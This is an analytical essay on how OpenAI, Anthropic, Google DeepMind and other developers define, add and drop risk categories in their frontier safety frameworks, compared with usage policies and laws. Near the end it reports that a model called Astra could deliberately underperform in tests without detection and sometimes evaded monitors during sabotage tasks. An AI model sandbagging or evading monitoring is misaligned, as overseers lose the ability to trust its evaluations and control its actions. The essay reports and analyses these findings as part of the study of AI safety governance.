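Developers date their frontier safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic also publish logs of the changes. Readers can therefore find out when a category appeared or disappeared, how its wording changed and what reason the company gave. The pattern of dates should differ depending on whether changes came from working practice, the hazard itself, outside ideas or the law.

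### Where the format came from

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a proposal to test models for dangerous capabilities during training and before release. The paper lists nine: cyberattacks, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, building AI systems, awareness of being an AI in a particular situation, and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). Some co-authors were academics, and others worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit.

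Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the Center's testing team, ARC Evals, examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. That September, the team proposed that companies adopt "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its current safeguards and what would make it stop. ARC Evals became METR later that year, and OpenAI still credited METR with the proposal in its governance framework of May 2026.

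Anthropic released the first company policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, within days of ARC Evals' post. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed in December with its own framework, which it presented partly as a way of meeting voluntary commitments it had made that July. It also acknowledged other organisations' scaling policies (OpenAI, 2023).

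Outside ideas thus explain much of the format, although they were only loosely "outside", since staff of three developers had helped to write the first list. They explain less about which of the nine capabilities a company picked and how it grouped them. OpenAI, for example, had headings for cyberattacks, weapons and persuasion, and put AI research and self-replication together under "model autonomy". It counted tests of deception under persuasion and had no heading for political strategy.

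OpenAI gave three reasons for its grouping. Adapting a model to one field may bring out abilities that a general test would miss, separate categories let the company use "domain-specific talent" to build tests, and safeguards limited to one field disrupt the rest of the product less. At least two of these reasons concern how OpenAI organises its work. Because the company stated them itself, they are direct evidence for the definition claim.

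### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI described its 2023 list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and expected to add to it. The second version, published in April 2025, had three tracked categories, down from four. It also added a class of *research categories* for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but did not meet the five criteria for tracking.

| Capability | December 2023 | April 2025 |
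|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with nuclear and radiological | Tracked, as a category of their own |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, with biological and chemical | Research category |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked, under model autonomy | Tracked, as "AI self-improvement" |
| Replicating and surviving without human help | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research category |
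| Long sequences of harmful actions without human direction | Partly covered by model autonomy | Research category |
| Underperforming in tests on purpose ("sandbagging") | No heading | Research category |
| Undermining safeguards | No heading; deception tests fell under persuasion | Research category |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |

OpenAI split model autonomy because, it wrote, self-improvement was a distinct danger and needed different evaluations. For replication and long-range autonomy, it considered its threat models too immature. (A threat model is an account of who or what would cause a harm, and by what steps.)

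OpenAI also changed the levels. In 2023 each category had four, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI scored a model both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was High or below. The 2025 version keeps only High and Critical and applies them to the capability itself, and OpenAI assesses separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI explained that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is a sensible reason if nobody at the company acted on those levels, but they were still useful to outsiders, because a move from Low to Medium showed that a model was getting closer to High.

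Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI changed several thresholds, some in its favour and some against it. In 2023 a model that enabled an expert to develop a new biological or chemical threat counted as High, even if the threat was weak, because OpenAI thought a weak new threat might be an early sign of a catastrophic one. In 2025 an expert's new threat counts only at Critical, and only if it is "highly dangerous", which gives OpenAI more freedom. For cyberattacks, one route to Critical used to require a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. The 2025 wording requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". That change made Critical easier to reach, and so the strictest duties more likely to apply, which is evidence against the view that companies revise their thresholds only to escape them.

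OpenAI defines its thresholds for AI self-improvement in terms of its own researchers and their pace of work. A model reaches High if its effect, measured against 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is that, for several months, generational improvements such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. An outsider can't apply either threshold without knowing how OpenAI's staff work and how fast. But the company's own pace is reasonable to measure, because the danger is that AI research inside a company runs ahead of its ability to supervise that research.

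### What follows when a harm must be measurable

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can test for it. A harm that nobody can yet test for therefore stays off the tracked list, however severe it might be. It gets no High or Critical level, so no test result can oblige OpenAI to delay a release because of it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". By that description, the list reflects OpenAI's readiness to act as much as the danger it sees. Nuclear weapons, for example, are on the research list despite their undisputed severity, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them.

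The pace of releases also affects which tests are useful to the company. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could improve its models more often than before and so needed automated tests that could keep up. Every covered model goes through these tests first. If its scores stay below levels OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, may conclude that the model does not have High capability and recommend nothing more. Slower studies are available, but mainly as a check on the automated tests. If a model did harm only by winning a user's trust over six months, a test that had to be finished between releases would probably miss it.

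Under this entry rule, uncertainty has opposite effects depending on whether a capability is already on the list. Doubt about a listed capability leads to caution. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. But if a capability is not yet listed, doubt about how to measure it keeps it off the list. Companies can therefore treat two equally poorly understood dangers very differently because only one is already listed.

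A good argument for the rule is that without a test, nobody can know when a threshold has been crossed, so a promise to halt there is either empty or arbitrary. OpenAI also committed to developing tests for its research categories and to moving those categories to tracked status once they mature. Some research categories already trigger requirements. For example, if a model rated High in any tracked category also has long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully).

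The soundness of the rule then depends on whether anyone builds the missing tests, and there has been some progress. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework sets out three tiers for loss of control. They cover deception, evasion of monitoring and the ability to gather resources against resistance, much of which the 2025 list had left in the research class. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but it was able to write them when Californian and European rules called for a framework, before it had moved any of these capabilities out of the research class in its own framework.

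### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI had been quite specific about persuasion before removing it from its list. In 2023 it reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes skilled human effort, whereas a model could produce it at almost no cost. It rated a model Medium if it persuaded as well as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, High if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

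OpenAI also tested o1, released in 2024, for persuasion, partly by comparing the model's arguments with people's replies on a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. It rated the model Medium for persuasion in its *system card*, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI could therefore measure persuasion in some way, but the 2025 criterion requires a measure that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and it is much more doubtful that success in arguments on Reddit does so.

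On persuasion, OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and mentioned its support for standards and state laws on labelling AI-generated content. It did not cite difficulty of measurement as a reason. It added that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm. Persuasion therefore seems to have failed the severity criterion, since a campaign could swing an election without killing thousands of people or destroying hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may also have thought the harm too gradual, but its explanation does not make clear which criterion applied.

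Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the argument "entirely unpersuasive to me". He accepted that society has to deal with some persuasion, such as the sort OpenAI had classed as Medium, but he thought no social response could cope with a model that met the old definition of Critical. He did not think OpenAI should pass on responsibility for High either. He also argued that the whole point of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

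This objection is strongest against OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out of the research categories as well, since it created those categories for capabilities that fail the criteria. A model able to make almost anyone act against their own interest could presumably persuade a laboratory technician to hand over a pathogen or an engineer to reveal a password. OpenAI might answer that its definition of long-range autonomy already includes "successful social engineering attacks". That covers a model that manipulates people on its own during an attack, but not a politician or fraudster who uses the model to manipulate people.

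Persuasion came back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", a category without tiers in OpenAI's governance framework. OpenAI called its approach exploratory because of the "nascency" of the risk area, although it had given persuasion four levels in 2023. It also said, after only hinting at this a year earlier, that many of these risks, including influence operations, are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release rather than by evaluating the model beforehand. The governance framework also covers the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the one in the Preparedness Framework. When it announced the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework, which still does not cover persuasion, as "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

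In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, this is well above Medium. The result does not show that a model could sway a whole country, let alone talk almost anyone into harming themselves, and a donation to charity falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

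The preprint appeared fourteen months after the decision, so it can't have been a reason for or against it. But it is now harder to defend leaving things as they are by saying that machine persuasion is too weak to matter, or that researchers cannot measure it against demanding human standards. The remaining defence is that the harm is of a different kind, which appears in how people use a model over time and which tests before release would mostly miss. I think this defence depends partly on the nature of persuasion and partly on the framework, which OpenAI built around tests before release.

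OpenAI moved the subject to several places, including its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and said that its current models do not yet fully reflect them. Rules of this sort may well reduce manipulation, but they set no level at which the company must hold back a release.

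### Google DeepMind's opposite decision

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a harm to its list. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, of May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It omitted persuasion, although researchers at the company had published tests of persuasion and deception two months earlier. The third version, of September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

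Google DeepMind said its new threshold for harmful manipulation put into practice its own research on how generative AI manipulates people. The European Union's Code of Practice may also have been a reason. In July 2025, before the threshold appeared, the Code listed harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. But the Code seems unlikely to have been the only reason, because Google DeepMind put the category in its main framework and gave it a threshold, when it could have confined it to a compliance document, as OpenAI later did.

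Within five months, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list and Google DeepMind added manipulation. The two companies were selling similar models in the same markets, so the hazard and the law do not explain the difference well. Their research interests and their views about what a framework is for are more likely explanations. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's old category measured how persuasive a model was, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold also requires a context in which the persuasion does severe damage. However, OpenAI could have adopted a narrower definition, which is easier to reconcile with a high bar for harm, instead of removing the category.

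### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic never had a persuasion threshold to remove. In the second version of its policy, of October 2024, it set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research, and left cyber operations for further investigation. In a note, it acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but judged that people did not yet understand the capability well enough for it to make commitments. This was in effect the measurability argument that OpenAI wrote down as a criterion six months later. Anthropic deals with persuasion in its rules for customers. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that a revised usage policy, in force from 12 November 2026, has a section on deceptive campaigns that covers fake accounts and tools for influence operations.

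Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The main change came with version 3.0, in February 2026. The original policy tied each level of capability to safeguards and a possible pause. The new one relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap of published goals and on periodic Risk Reports with provisions for external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers the AI Safety Levels, which organised the first policy, in notes in an appendix.

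Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy drew on more than two years' experience and was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Critics focused on what the new version removed. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, writing for himself rather than Anthropic, expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

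Karnofsky's point is correct about the text, but it makes the earlier thresholds look less like facts about danger. If a developer may relax its response to a dangerous capability because a rival has not matched it, that response depends partly on competitors. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI has a comparable clause, under which it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Such clauses change what follows from a dangerous capability without changing how the capability is defined. One argument for them is that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone.

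Anthropic also keeps a version history for its new Roadmap, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which archives goals the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around the filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, ahead of a January deadline. A public goal with a date is easier to check than a promise to have "adequate" safeguards. But it measures the company's own work, and the danger could grow faster than that work even if the company completed every goal.

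### Thresholds in use in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming model Astra. On 18 August, after one of its evaluations had led to a break-in at the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, still under the 2025 framework.

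The evidence for that designation shows how much a threshold leaves to judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to decide whether success against a few difficult targets was enough. It decided that it was, which brought the company extra duties but may also have advertised the model's power. The same results would not have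 met this part of the 2023 definition, which referred to all software projects, although Astra might have qualified under another part, on carrying out novel attacks from start to finish.

OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls, stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Other work on Astra continued under stricter conditions. The framework requires a halt at Critical until safeguards are adequate. Whether these pauses were that halt depends on when one thinks the duty began, because OpenAI made the formal designation only after it had the safeguards. The threshold did affect practice, delaying some of the company's work, but OpenAI also chose the date of the designation and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

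Anthropic's policy now has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). Version 3.3 of the policy, dated 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons. Two weeks later, in the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revision among the changes since the previous report, along with a new threshold for the automation of AI research.

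The timing of the revision is weak evidence of why Anthropic made it. Anthropic may have changed the threshold to keep its model from crossing it, or staff assessing a powerful model may have found the old wording unclear and fixed it. In either case, the revision would come shortly before a decision. Applying the old and new wording to the same test results would be more informative, because it would show whether the revision changed the verdict. Even if it did, establishing Anthropic's reasons would require drafts, minutes or testimony from the people involved.

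A company's motives are no easier to infer from its good conduct. In an exchange Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including strict filtering of biological questions and the delay of a model, and remarked that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The same is true of the decisions on Calvin's list. Version histories are good evidence of what a company changed, when, and how it justified the change in public, but poor evidence of what its staff wanted.

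Later in the year, both companies held back work for reasons that their published thresholds do not fully cover. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety and security standards, not to any incident. Anthropic also activated part of its scaling policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That article is an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, so it is weak evidence for anything more specific.

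OpenAI's promised rewrite does not seem to have appeared by the end of November 2026, but the company had changed its procedures in the meantime. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it goes to the public, with safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. These reviews depend on what a model can reach at each stage and apply whether or not it has crossed a threshold for a particular harm.

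A proposal that OpenAI published at the end of the month would go further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends that developers agree on shared capability thresholds based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first token (a word or part of a word) of a text, p₂ to the next, and so on up to pₙ, then

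perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and proposes using it alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity is easy to measure, and developers routinely do so. Comparing companies' models would require testing them on the same text, which none had seen in training, and correcting for the different ways they divide text into tokens. The larger difference from the 2023 and 2025 lists is that perplexity is not tied to a specific harm. A perplexity threshold could therefore apply to a model whose dangers nobody had yet categorised. This partly answers the objection to listing only dangers that can be measured, though developers would still not know from perplexity what to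 guard against.

For the first such threshold, OpenAI suggests requiring developers to show that they can still monitor their models. It had recent reason for concern, because its *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, had reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra could underperform on purpose ("sandbag") without detection when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks the testers had set. The framework under which OpenAI released Astra still classed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories.

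## Comparing risk lists across companies, laws and reports to investors

The version histories of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies show when each company changed its list of risks. Another approach is to compare lists that different organisations kept at about the same time. If organisations with similar models list different risks, something other than the models must explain the difference, perhaps the products each company sells, the laws it has to obey, the readers it writes for or the habits of its staff.

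The weak point in this reasoning is that "similar" models may differ in ways that matter. A company whose models make pictures has to think about faked nude photographs, while a company that sells only text has less reason to. Comparing several documents from one company about its own models avoids much of this problem.

### What developers forbid their customers to do

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) gives a baseline from mid-2024. It sorts every risk its researchers found in 24 documents into one taxonomy with 314 entries. Eight of the documents are government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The other sixteen come from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu. Most of the company documents are *acceptable use policies*, which list what customers may not do with a model. The researchers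 left out frontier safety frameworks because they wanted company rules to compare with legal prohibitions.

The researchers read each document line by line, without using language models, and gave each risk a standard wording, so that two differently worded bans on unqualified legal advice count as one entry. They then grouped the 314 entries into 45 categories, the 45 into 16 broader ones, and the 16 into four.

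The total of 314 is inflated, because 132 of the entries (42%) come from pairing every item in one short list with every item in another. Seventy-two combine a way of violating privacy with a type of sensitive data, and sixty combine a discriminatory act with a protected characteristic such as age or caste. The 45 categories are therefore a better basis for comparison.

The researchers grouped the sixteen company documents into thirteen sets. Four of the 45 categories appear in every set: privacy violations, sensitive data, harassment, and other criminal activity. Three more, including child sexual abuse, are missing from only one set each. The documents agree less on the specific risks within the categories. For example, the taxonomy lists eleven forms of harassment, including threats and publishing someone's address, and no company's policy covers more than six.

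Of the nine companies, only Stability AI had a policy that singled out non-consensual nudity, apparently because it was a leading maker of image generators. The law seems to explain most of the other differences. Only the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, had rules on disrupting social order, offensive language, unfair market practices and fraudulent schemes. DeepSeek, which covered the most categories overall, was also the only company to offer its services in all three jurisdictions.

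Neither explains why DeepSeek's own documents differed so much. The terms for its online platform covered nearly every category of harmful content, but the licence for its downloadable model covered only five of seventeen in detail. Meta did the opposite and wrote more detailed rules for its downloadable Llama models than for its own assistant. DeepSeek may have written fewer rules for its downloadable model because a company can hardly enforce them against people who run the model on their own computers. But Meta had the same problem, so local habits or legal advice probably had some influence.

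No company's policy mentioned harm to workers, such as intrusive surveillance by employers, although President Biden's 2023 executive order did. Companies that sell software to employers may prefer not to raise the subject. The type of document may also help explain the omission. An acceptable use policy can forbid customers from spying on staff, but customers who replace staff with a model are often using the product as intended.

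Listing more risks does not necessarily make AI safer. The researchers think some entries that appear only in Chinese documents, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship.

### Twelve frontier safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the documents that the earlier study left out. Twenty companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework at or after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve of them had done so by December 2025. The table below sorts the dangers that METR found in each framework. The entry for Anthropic refers to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

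| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | None |
| OpenAI | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | Manipulation, misalignment |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | Other advanced autonomy |
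| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | None |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | Self-replication |
| Meta | Biological, chemical | Yes | No | None |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | No | None |
| xAI | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Not named | Loss of control |
| Naver | Biochemical | Not named | Not named | Loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | No | Manipulation, discrimination on a large scale |
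| Cohere | No | Malware | No | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |

Eleven of the twelve companies list biological weapons or a class that includes them. They may agree because the danger is real, as the experts who advise them believe. But their frameworks have common sources, and most of the companies made the same promise in Seoul, so their judgements are far from independent.

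Cohere's list is more informative because it departs from the pattern. The company sells mainly to businesses, and its list covers things they would worry about, such as insecure code and discriminatory decisions. It left nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication off the list, arguing that research on them was immature and often lacked clear threat models. Magic had access to the same research and listed self-replication. The two companies apparently disagreed about how much evidence should be required to list a danger, and testing a model cannot settle that.

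How a company builds its list can also affect what is on it. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the steps that a model might make possible. A model that speeds up AI research causes no catastrophe by itself, which may be why Meta's list omits this capability. OpenAI and Anthropic start from the capability and ask what it could lead to. Meta's business does not easily explain the omission, since Meta also employs many AI researchers whose work a model could speed up.

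METR's excerpts on biological weapons also bear on the claim about definitions. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft describes someone with a scientific or technical education as "medium-skilled", and rates a model High if it meaningfully helps such a person with a known weapon. It reserves Critical for models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's novice therefore resembles Microsoft's medium-skilled actor, and the two companies' High thresholds are closer than they appear.

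Google DeepMind's threshold differs in substance because it depends on expected harm. A model reaches it if the help it gives to people with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how much the model helps each of them. An uplift study with volunteers could show that a model had reached OpenAI's threshold, but Google DeepMind would still need to estimate the number of attackers. The two companies could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions from the same experiment.

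### What the scores of the frameworks measure

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. With weights w that add up to 1, and max(sₖ) for the highest score any company received on criterion k,

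ceiling = w₁ × max(s₁) + w₂ × max(s₂) + … + w₆₅ × max(s₆₅).

The result was 54%. No company has such a framework, but each of its provisions exists somewhere, so impossible requirements alone don't explain the low scores.

Two of the scoring criteria concern how companies choose which risks to list. The first is whether a company explains why it leaves risks out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it. OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for including a risk, but according to Stelling and colleagues, neither says which criteria each excluded risk fails to meet. Readers of OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion also could not tell which criterion it failed. The second scoring criterion is whether a company has a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and no company scored above 10% on it.

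As written, the frameworks describe how to watch for known dangers but hardly mention how to find and add new ones. This supports the selection claim, though the study assessed only the frameworks themselves. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but received no credit for it, because a paper does not commit the company to continuing the practice.

The marks also reflect the people who gave them. All six authors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, and the criteria come from an earlier proposal by one of them, Siméon Campos. Companies lost marks for lacking a chief risk officer, which specialists in risk management would be quick to notice. The study discloses that SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which finished third with 24%.

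AI Lab Watch ranked the companies differently because it looks at a wider range of safety work. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%, because Meta's framework contains firmer promises. A company that promises little will score badly on their scale even if it does good work, and one that promises a lot may score well even if it breaks its word.

None of the twelve is Chinese. Three Chinese companies, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework when the assessment closed. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Yet DeepSeek had the broadest list of prohibited uses in 2024. Its models could presumably help with a pathogen or a cyberattack about as much as comparable American models could, so their capabilities do not explain why DeepSeek had such a broad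 list but no framework.

Chinese law offers a better explanation. The official security requirements for generative AI list 31 risks that companies must address. Judging by the examples, most involve harmful content. No comparable rule required DeepSeek to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though it may have tested for such capabilities without disclosing it.

### Did the laws copy the companies?

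Similar categories now appear in legislation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare company policies with two American state laws (California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act) and with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They sort risks under four headings and judge whether each source includes them fully, partly or not at all.

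Information security, which covers the theft of models and user data, is fully included everywhere. The company policies and the two state laws partly include intentional misuse and unintended system behaviour, such as a model deleting important files, while the European code fully includes both. The company policies and the European code partly include emergent social phenomena, which cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The state laws leave these out.

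The state laws match the company policies under three of the four headings, and the European code matches them under two. California and the EU regulate many of the same models but differ under three headings, which suggests that the hazard alone does not determine the categories. The comparison is too coarse to show who copied whom, because "partly included" might mean that a text omits one minor example or nearly everything, and two texts with that label may include different parts.

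The wording of the rules is better evidence. In the passage METR quotes, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European code requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Companies began publishing policies of this kind in September 2023, before the code appeared in July 2025 and SB 53 in September 2025.

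Legislators could have addressed the risks of pathogens and cyberattacks through licences, strict liability or a design standard, but they chose capability thresholds that developers write for themselves. The format therefore probably reached the law from METR and the companies, through the Seoul summit. Stelling and colleagues likewise describe the frameworks as a source for legislation. This is fairly good evidence for the feedback claim as it applies to the format.

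The law has also changed what companies write. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework uses nearly the same figures. Anthropic also published a separate compliance document in December 2025, alongside its scaling policy.

Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer loose wording. If future frameworks use more phrases such as "where appropriate", the reason may be the law rather than a change in anyone's view of the danger.

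China is the clearest case of categories passing from law to companies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found 20 of its 45 categories in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each covered more than 90% of them. Several of these concerns were already in Chinese internet regulations before chatbots became popular, so the chatbot companies cannot have been their source.

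The US executive order had its own category, harm to workers, which no company adopted. The Chinese rules were binding, whereas the order's requirements for companies were mostly voluntary. The contrast suggests that developers adopt a government's categories when they have to, although the sample is only two Chinese companies and one American category. This explanation also fits the timing of Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation.

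The finished texts cannot show whether the individual risks in the laws came from the companies, from a source that companies and lawmakers both used, or from the hazard itself. To find out, someone would have to check whether wording from companies' comments on each draft of a law appears in the next draft.

Auditors also influence the categories. Brundage and colleagues limit their four headings to harms directly attributable to something a company did or failed to do. They leave out what they call structural risks, such as the gradual loss of skills among people who let AI do their thinking. An auditor can inspect a company's safeguards but would struggle to establish which company caused a country's decline in skills, so the limit is sensible for an audit. It also suits the working methods of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models for developers and employ several of the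 contributors.

They checked the headings against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. Every incident fitted a heading, apart from minor harms and accidents with specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This suggests that the headings cover sudden harms well, but it is little evidence that they cover slow ones, because the database records events rather than gradual changes such as the loss of a skill over twenty years.

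### What companies tell the public

Google publishes several lists of risks for different readers. Its frontier safety framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Its rules for Gemma users prohibit unlicensed medical, legal and accounting work, and its public posts discuss biased outputs, misinformation and models that deceive their developers. The framework leaves out bias and the Gemma rules leave out misalignment, so a critic who read only one of them might wrongly conclude that Google ignores the missing risk.

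It is therefore a mistake to speak of "the" risk list of a developer. The selection claim needs to name a document.

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote for the public. They searched each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and took the first 25 relevant results, finishing in July 2025. Most were blog posts and opinion pieces. They used *critical discourse analysis*, which examines how a text's language establishes authority and makes some arrangements seem natural.

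They found that the companies discuss a broad range of risks, from bias to extinction, and present safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society. The documents are much vaguer about who is accountable for harm after it happens. The companies welcome regulation but want it limited. Anthropic, for example, asked for rules that are "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

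De and colleagues interpret this as a way of gaining authority while keeping outside control weak. The quotations support the claim that the companies prefer light regulation, but they do not show why. Anthropic's stated reason was that a clumsy law could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes, and someone with no shares in the company might think the same. Researchers would have to ask readers how they respond to the language to find out whether it increases the companies' authority.

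The result also depends on the coders. Two of the authors developed the codes by testing them on small samples, and one of them then coded all 75 documents. Before they started, they had defined safety broadly enough to include equal access, inclusion and accountability. A reader who thinks of safety as preventing accidents would have coded some passages differently and might not have counted vagueness about accountability as a finding about safety. The authors have published their documents and codebook, so others can repeat the coding.

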